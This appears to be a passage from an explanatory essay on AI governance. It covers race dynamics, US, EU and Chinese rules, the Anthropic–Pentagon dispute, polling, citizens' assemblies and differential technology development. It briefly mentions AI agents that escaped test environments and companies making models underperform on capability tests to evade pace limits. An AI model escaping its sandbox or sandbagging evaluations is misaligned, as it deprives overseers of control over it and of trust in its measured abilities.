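O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in a December 2025 essay in *Noema* that the leaders' predictions are a way of holding on to power. He says executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology present themselves as reluctant guardians whom society can't do without. In his view, when they call superintelligence inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it. Investors then fund it, researchers move to the companies that have the money, and other kinds of AI lose support, all of which helps the prediction come true. Meanwhile, he writes, governments give less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic monitoring.

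Amodei's writing gives him some support. In "The Adolescence of Technology", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei called humanity's coming test "both turbulent and inevitable". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was stressing that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and societies. Both can be true, since powerful AI might be bound to arrive while how it arrives remains open. But the distinction leaves Amodei's own decision to build it largely out of the debate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

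Other parts of O'Sullivan's case look weaker now. He described superintelligence as speculative and noted that forecasts of human-level AI had slipped for decades, but within a year AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He also thought the companies' warnings served to keep regulation minimal, and he dismissed Anthropic's caution as "safety theatre". But in June 2026 Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, and that autumn OpenAI gave up a planned release. Coxon says he heard executives express their fear more strongly in private, which suggests that it is real. Sincere warnings can still benefit whoever gives them, so O'Sullivan's point about their political effect doesn't depend on motives.

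The developers answer that staying out would leave the field to people who care less. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, because its benefits were so great. Amodei argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of those benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks, who said companies keep building despite their worries because they fear "less responsible" competitors and face commercial pressure.

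When one AI company refuses work, a rival sometimes takes it. When Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But the case for a careful company joining the race has to include the harm it does by joining as well as the harm it prevents. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 10% chance, and the careful one has a 40% chance of winning the race. Its joining lowers the risk by 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds five points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is one point higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

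Nobody knows how much the added competition matters, but the history of the industry suggests that it does. Each new company promised to do better than the last and became another competitor. Altman and Musk started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first. People who left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after attacking OpenAI's approach.

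In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, has good values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival meets these conditions, and it has kept competing.

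## What governments decide about the course of AI

AI companies can choose their own aims only as far as governments let them. With medicines, a government can pay for faster research, require safety trials, restrict who may prescribe a drug, or give malaria research priority over baldness research. Governments can likewise influence how fast AI develops, what risks it poses, how it may be used, and what it is developed for. Most measures so far concern the first three.

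### Speed

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, and its measures include quicker permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and more exports of American AI to allies. The United States could win that race just by having better AI than China, whatever people used the AI for.

President Trump has kept to this course, telling the United Nations in September 2026 that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only federal agencies.

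On 6 November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). He now uses the term for all AI, so he may have meant only that he supports AI, and the remark is weak evidence that the government has adopted AI far beyond human ability as a goal. Two weeks later he sounded more cautious. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying "it may be too super" and that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, would agree on "joint guardrails".

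Governments can also slow a rival down. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, and it added new restrictions around the time the two presidents met in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Slowing a country's own companies is more controversial. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could begin alone, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal if American companies slowed down. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up.

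The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, contains the strongest proposal before Congress for slowing AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

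Limits on capabilities and limits on chips both have weaknesses. If the center allowed a company's best model to gain seven points a year on Epoch's index, half the recent trend, the company could make its models underperform on the tests or improve abilities that the tests leave out. Chips are easier to count, but a freeze on chips would still allow a lot of progress if better methods let a company do three times as much with the same chips each year.

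A bigger problem is that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become 32 times as long in that period.

A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 would take effect on 1 April 2027 and apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits. One would cap the share of a company's computing power that it can use for this research, and the other would make it wait before using a new model to automate the research, much as Amodei has proposed. Because the cap is a percentage, a company could still do more research by buying more chips, as long as it used enough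 of them for other work, such as serving customers. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

### Risks

The Trump administration spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, and mainly tried to override state safety laws. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, that changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

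The administration still prefers promises to laws. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have independent board members review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but he announced no way to enforce it and continued to oppose federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still not have a report a year later.

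Three proposals in Congress would replace promises with law. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would demand, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
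| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Companies already use models that the public never sees. Testing models before internal use would address this problem, which the other two bills mostly do not cover.

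None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jacobs now calls federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, Maloy. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

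CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign governments increasingly require companies to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. Such laws mostly let companies decide what limits to set in their frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act grants more power than any of these laws. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers those tests. If so,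 the Commission has less power over models in development than over models on sale.

China is also preparing tighter rules. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs notes that it may express the journal's own view rather than a policy change.

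The two presidents differ more clearly over international rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

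Broader efforts also focus on risk. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The United States and China didn't sign it, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera. These efforts could affect which models companies release, but they don't set out what AI should be for.

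### Permitted uses

Governments can ban a use without restricting the technology behind it. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned most software that reads workers' emotions. It has also banned social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The Act exempts military systems.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company can limit how a government uses its AI. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other companies AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use for spying or sabotage.

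The government and Anthropic each have a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders, who control most of the company's decisions, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't disable a system during a war. Anthropic can answer that suppliers are normally free to decide what they sell, and that a contract may be the only protection when the law doesn't yet address the technology. A customer who disagrees can buy elsewhere without labeling the company a threat.

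Each side has won a ruling in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

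Both rulings can stand for now because the courts applied different laws. Together they suggest that the government may not punish a company for its opinions, but may exclude a supplier it thinks could interfere with military systems. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other developers too, since they all influence their models through training and updates. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to build AI for weapons.

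Anthropic can decide what it will supply, but the government chooses its suppliers, so it has the advantage as long as another capable company is willing, as OpenAI was. Even if each of four capable companies independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. A single company's refusal therefore affects who supplies the AI more than what the military does with it.

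Governments may accept limits from each other more readily than from a supplier. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That sounds close to one of the limits Anthropic wanted. But "involved" also describes an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute, and China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

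### Purpose

The governments' own plans only partly support the common claim that the United States is racing toward superintelligence while China wants to spread useful AI through its economy.

China's State Council, its cabinet, published its "AI+" policy in August 2025. The policy covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The American AI Action Plan has no comparable targets and puts much more emphasis on dominance.

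America's 2025 plan says that slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, is holding back AI's benefits, and it proposes ways to speed adoption up. China has aimed to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when its State Council set the goal of becoming the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Neither country's 2025 plan makes superintelligence an official goal.

The contrast is weaker still among companies. DeepSeek's founder wants to build AGI, and jacquesthibs reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The two governments emphasise different things, but that doesn't show they are heading towards different outcomes.

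The AI+ policy comes closer than most measures to stating a purpose, because it names areas of life where the government wants AI to help. But its target of 90% adoption doesn't specify what people should gain. A hospital that used an AI agent to find tumours earlier would count toward the target, and so would an office that used one to write unnecessary reports.

In November 2025, US President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists access to government data, supercomputers and AI models. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The government has chosen one purpose for AI and is using its own laboratories to pursue it.

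Such choices are rare in American AI policy. Leicht, who writes about AI politics and wants accelerationists to offer voters more, complains in *Failing the Future* that the White House's proposed framework for AI law mostly addresses which compromises its supporters will accept, rather than "where do we want this to go". A government may have good reasons to leave that question open, since citizens disagree and officials often back the wrong technology. But companies and their customers then settle it through what they build and buy.

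## What the public wants and how it could have a say

Most people have little say in what governments and companies decide about AI. Repeated polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want AI development to go more slowly, but the polls give little idea of what people want AI to be for.

### What people tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too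 fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. The White House's AI plan, by contrast, makes the AI race its first priority.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Nearly three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

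Questions about superintelligence get similar answers. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey described superintelligence as AI that outsmarts people in almost every area, from science to persuasion. It found that 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

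There is less agreement about who should be in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. They put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies.

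Americans are about 4% of the world's people and seem unusually worried about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about a third of people in the typical country. Neither result shows what people elsewhere think about the pace of AI development, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down.

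### How the wording changes the answers

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a February survey that counted people who weren't sure. The AP-NORC poll has nearly the same headline figure, but almost everyone in it picked one of the other three answers.

| Pace of AI | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
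| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in the Pew survey thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or unsure people may choose "about right" when they have no better way to express doubt.

Support for regulation depends on the alternative people are offered. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, 86% said yes. In August, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked people to choose between two positions. 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. "Independent safety standards" sounds milder than "strict regulation",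 and the Rutgers question also gave people a reason to choose minimal regulation.

Support for a pause also depends on the options a poll offers. Just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause when the Future of Life Institute asked about one, but only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who support a pause in a yes-or-no question are probably expressing a more general wish for caution.

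Definitions can also change the answer. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and over two-thirds agreed with it. The proposed ban covers AI that can surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. That definition may have raised support, since few voters probably want a machine they can't turn off.

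Most voters favoured caution on AI even when a poll question mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In another Fox poll, 77% considered federal AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). But a question about one issue can't show whether people would put regulation ahead of rent or health care when they vote.

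### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and keep control. The institute's better-known letter of March 2023 had instead asked for a pause of a fixed length, six months, in training the most powerful models.

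The signers, who had little else in common, included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people later added their names. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying systems close to it, so a strict ban could prevent the research needed to lift it. The statement also doesn't specify whose support counts or how much is enough. China and India together have about a third of the world's people. If most of them wanted superintelligence and most Americans and Europeans didn't, people could reasonably disagree about whether the public had agreed. The Bryson Gillette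 poll suggests that the second condition is far from being met in the United States.

### Whether people are owed a say

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy but are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. An opinion piece on Common Dreams adds that these companies "are not democratic institutions", though their systems could change who holds political power.

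Public consent might matter for AI as it does in medicine. Doctors may not test a risky drug on people who haven't agreed to take it, even if they expect it to help. Several AI leaders say their technology could kill everyone, and nobody can opt out of that risk by refusing to use a chatbot. This argument for consent doesn't depend on whether the companies are right about the benefits.

However, a patient can refuse a drug individually, while eight billion people can't each have a veto over AI. Stopping also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as someone with a disease that faster research might have cured. The case for consent is therefore better understood as a case for a fair way to decide together, such as requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population, as Häggström would.

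One objection to giving the public a say is that experts would decide better. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, test this objection for the narrower decision of who should set the rules that AI systems follow. Defenders of democracy often cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 60% chance of finding it, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

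Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom judge independently, and that experts could get the same benefit by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, while people often defend democracy by saying that nobody can be sure what is right. Defenders of democracy can also argue that people know their own interests better than experts do, but they then have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against those interests.

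These are good objections to the claim that the public makes better decisions, but they don't show that experts should decide everything. A computer scientist may know more than a bus driver about the chance that a model escapes control, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the bus driver's family should bear for the sake of better medicines.

Another reply is that the public already chooses, by buying some products and ignoring others. The argument works fairly well for a model's behaviour. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. If users can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has forced anything on them, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't force its customers to be vegans. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, its makers do have power over them.

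By the same reasoning, buying is a poor way to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, because nobody can switch to a world without it. Purchases also give more influence to people with more money, and none to someone who loses a job to software that an employer bought. Using AI doesn't necessarily mean approving of where it is heading, and Rutgers University found that some users are worried too.

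People also point out, mostly correctly, that nobody held a vote on electricity, the car or the internet, although elected governments later decided where cables could run and how fast people could drive. Voters have occasionally stopped a technology even at a late stage. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the opening of a finished nuclear power station, which never produced any nuclear power. More importantly, societies could correct their mistakes with cars after the first ones were on the road, and they might not get that chance with superintelligence.

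Steingrüber and Baum note that democracy has problems too, since someone has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote on them. What everyone accepts may also be too little to guide an AI system. For example, nearly everyone could agree that it shouldn't help a murderer, but that wouldn't settle what it should tell a teenager about abortion. They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them while making sure no single AI system becomes unavoidable.

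### Ways of asking people

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to learn before they decide. Organisers pick the members by lot, roughly as a court picks a jury, and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members question experts and campaigners, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. The government then held a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

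Belgium tried the method on AI in 2024. It brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss what the European Union should do about AI. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel had a better chance of influencing later policy than the Act itself.

In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let the public write rules for a chatbot in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept relevant statements that had support across different groups of voters and rewrote them as a constitution. A constitution is a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and correct its own answers.

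About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later used a principle about disability rights from the experiment for its Claude 3 models, a small change to a product that many people used.

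The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round. Participants answer questions in their own words and rate one another's answers, and software uses the ratings to estimate which answers different groups would accept. In 2025, participants tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them and more than their own elected representatives. The project publishes the results for developers to use, but no developer has to act on them.

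These methods all take up people's time, and few people could study every technical decision. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could speak for them. The team recruited Americans with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and analysed the results for 746 of them. Each had to divide a budget among four priorities on some topic in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the choices included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three procedures in random order:

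- taking part directly in a written discussion with four AI agents
- giving an interview to an agent, which then took part in the discussion for them
- giving an interview to a single AI system, which wrote the budget without any discussion.

Participants rated direct discussion highest, at an average of 7.6 out of 10, followed by having an agent speak for them (6.9) and the single AI (6.1). The paper's summary reports that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On these ratings, the agents closed just over half of the gap. Direct discussion also changed people's own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 with agents. Someone who sends an agent may therefore learn less from the argument, which is part of the benefit of deliberation.

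In 5,947 further discussions between agents representing invented people, the team tested what gives an agent influence, measured by how close the group's final budget was to the one its person wanted. For example, if a person wanted to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between four priorities and the group chose 25% for each, the two budgets were 80% the same. Agents got closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence than those running on the other four models. A wealthy campaign could use these tactics to sway a public consultation. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

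Each participant in the direct discussion talked only with AIs, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a discussion among people. When asked to imagine such a discussion, participants split evenly between preferring it and preferring the agents. In an earlier trial with written policies instead of budgets, the agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, which suggests they were too polite to represent real disagreement. The budgets were an exercise and didn't change any policy.

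### Having a say without having authority

Most of these experiments are about how a model should behave or how to manage its risks, and very few address whether anyone should build it, or why.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) criticises this kind of participation because people can influence a system's answers and still have no authority over the categories it uses or over later changes to it. In one project he examines, community organisations helped train a model to draw better public spaces. Workshops reduced participants' 634 initial concepts to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and majority votes became the training targets. The trained model's images were more popular than the original model's, but people often rated two images as equal. They may have seen a trade-off, or thought that a picture couldn't show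 whether a street felt safe. A method that learns only which image won would lose that information.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index that scores developers on how far the people affected by AI can shape it. The index gives equal weight to participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. A company gets no credit for a feedback form unless it also publishes what it did with the suggestions. When evidence is missing, the score is a range. If there is public evidence on four practices out of ten, and those four average 0.75, the company scores 0.30 if the missing six count as zero and 0.90 if they count as perfect. A wide range therefore shows that much of the evidence is not public. But a company could probably get credit for consulting people about how its chatbot should behave, even if it decided to build superintelligence without consulting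 them.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a precedent for letting the public decide whether research should happen at all. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments that combine genes from different species. The city council suspended the riskier work and appointed a board of residents from outside the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the experiments with stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made those safeguards law in 1977. The city could do this because the laboratory was inside its borders, whereas an AI company could move its training to another country.

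In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to each stage of AI development. They also start with whether anyone should develop a system for a given use at all, and they would require separate approval for each use.

### When there is no majority to follow

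Even a fair vote on the course of AI might not produce a clear answer. Suppose the public is split into three equal groups that each rank three policies: speeding up AI progress, redirecting it toward other uses, or pausing it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Faster | Redirect | Pause |
| Reformers | Redirect | Pause | Faster |
| Sceptics | Pause | Faster | Redirect |

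The sceptics would prefer to pause, but if AI is going ahead anyway, they trust governments to steer it even less than they trust companies. In a vote between "faster" and "redirect", the optimists and the sceptics choose "faster", which wins two to one. "Redirect" beats "pause" by the same margin, and "pause" beats "faster", so every policy loses to one of the others.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If people first choose between "faster" and "redirect", "faster" wins and then loses to "pause". If they start with "redirect" and "pause", "redirect" wins and then loses to "faster". If they start with "pause" and "faster", "pause" wins and then loses to "redirect". The policy left out of the first vote always wins, even though nobody changes their mind or votes dishonestly.

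Bachmann and colleagues adapt a common standard from social choice theory, under which a system should not select an outcome if a majority prefers another available one. The standard rules out all three policies in this example. They suggest measuring how often an AI system breaks such standards, because they don't expect any system to meet them perfectly.

Real opinions don't have to form a cycle. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in one-to-one choices. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, chose the options, and a different list might have produced a different winner.

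A cycle is also much less likely if speed is the only issue. If people rank policies only by how close they are to their preferred speed, the middle voter's preferred speed beats any other, because at least half of voters will side with it against anything faster or slower. Adding "redirect" raises a second question, about direction, and then no policy is guaranteed to beat all the others.

Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median for setting numerical limits. If five groups want a medical AI to miss at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 serious illnesses per thousand patients, the median is 3 and the average is 6.2. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 100, the average rises to 22.2 but the median stays at 3. The median could be used to set a limit on risk or on the pace of progress, but it couldn't be used to choose between curing diseases and making people richer, because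 those aims have no natural order from low to high.

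## Speeding up some technologies before others

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop may still agree that a vaccine should arrive before the virus it protects against. Ord's result supports this policy because, if advancing all of progress together can do little good, or even harm, the gains have to come from advancing some parts more than others.

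### From Bostrom's principle to a policy

Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With advanced nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defensive systems in place before many countries had offensive ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the principle to AI. The online guide *differential technology development* quotes his advice to "attend to the relative speed with which different technologies are developed". Funders can influence that relative speed by giving or withholding money.

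The policy still makes sense under a moderate form of determinism. Even if every important technology will arrive eventually, people may be able to change when it arrives, as Clancy thinks, and a defence is far more useful two years before the attack than two years after it.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. The paper starts from climate policy, where governments already favour low-emission technologies, and argues that the same approach could reduce other risks. Coal power illustrates its categories. A coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology because its emissions warm the climate. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the chimney and a sea wall that protects a town from rising water are both risk-reducing technologies. A solar farm is a substitute because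 it supplies the same electricity with much less risk.

Substitutes are politically useful because people don't have to give anything up. Even the founders of Mechanize accept that societies can hold back a technology when something else does the job nearly as well. In medicine, a program that only reads scans might replace a general AI agent that could also send emails and spend money.

The policy works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and his co-authors think both are sometimes possible. In their 2024 journal version, they renamed the principle "risk-sensitive innovation".

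### A defence that comes two years late

Suppose researchers are on course to develop a means of attack, such as a way to design a dangerous virus, in year 5, and a defence against it, such as a very fast vaccine, in year 7. The table shows what happens if they work faster.

| Change | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Time without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
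| Both take 30% less time | Year 3.5 | Year 4.9 | 1.4 years |
| Only the defence takes 30% less time | Year 5 | Year 4.9 | None |

If each year without a defence carries a 10% chance of disaster, the total risk is 19% with no change and about 14% if everything speeds up. General acceleration helps a little, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give, but the danger starts a year and a half sooner. If only the defence speeds up, it arrives before the danger, but only by about five weeks. If the defence was actually on course for year 8, the same 30% cut would bring it to year 5.6, leaving about seven months of danger without a defence.

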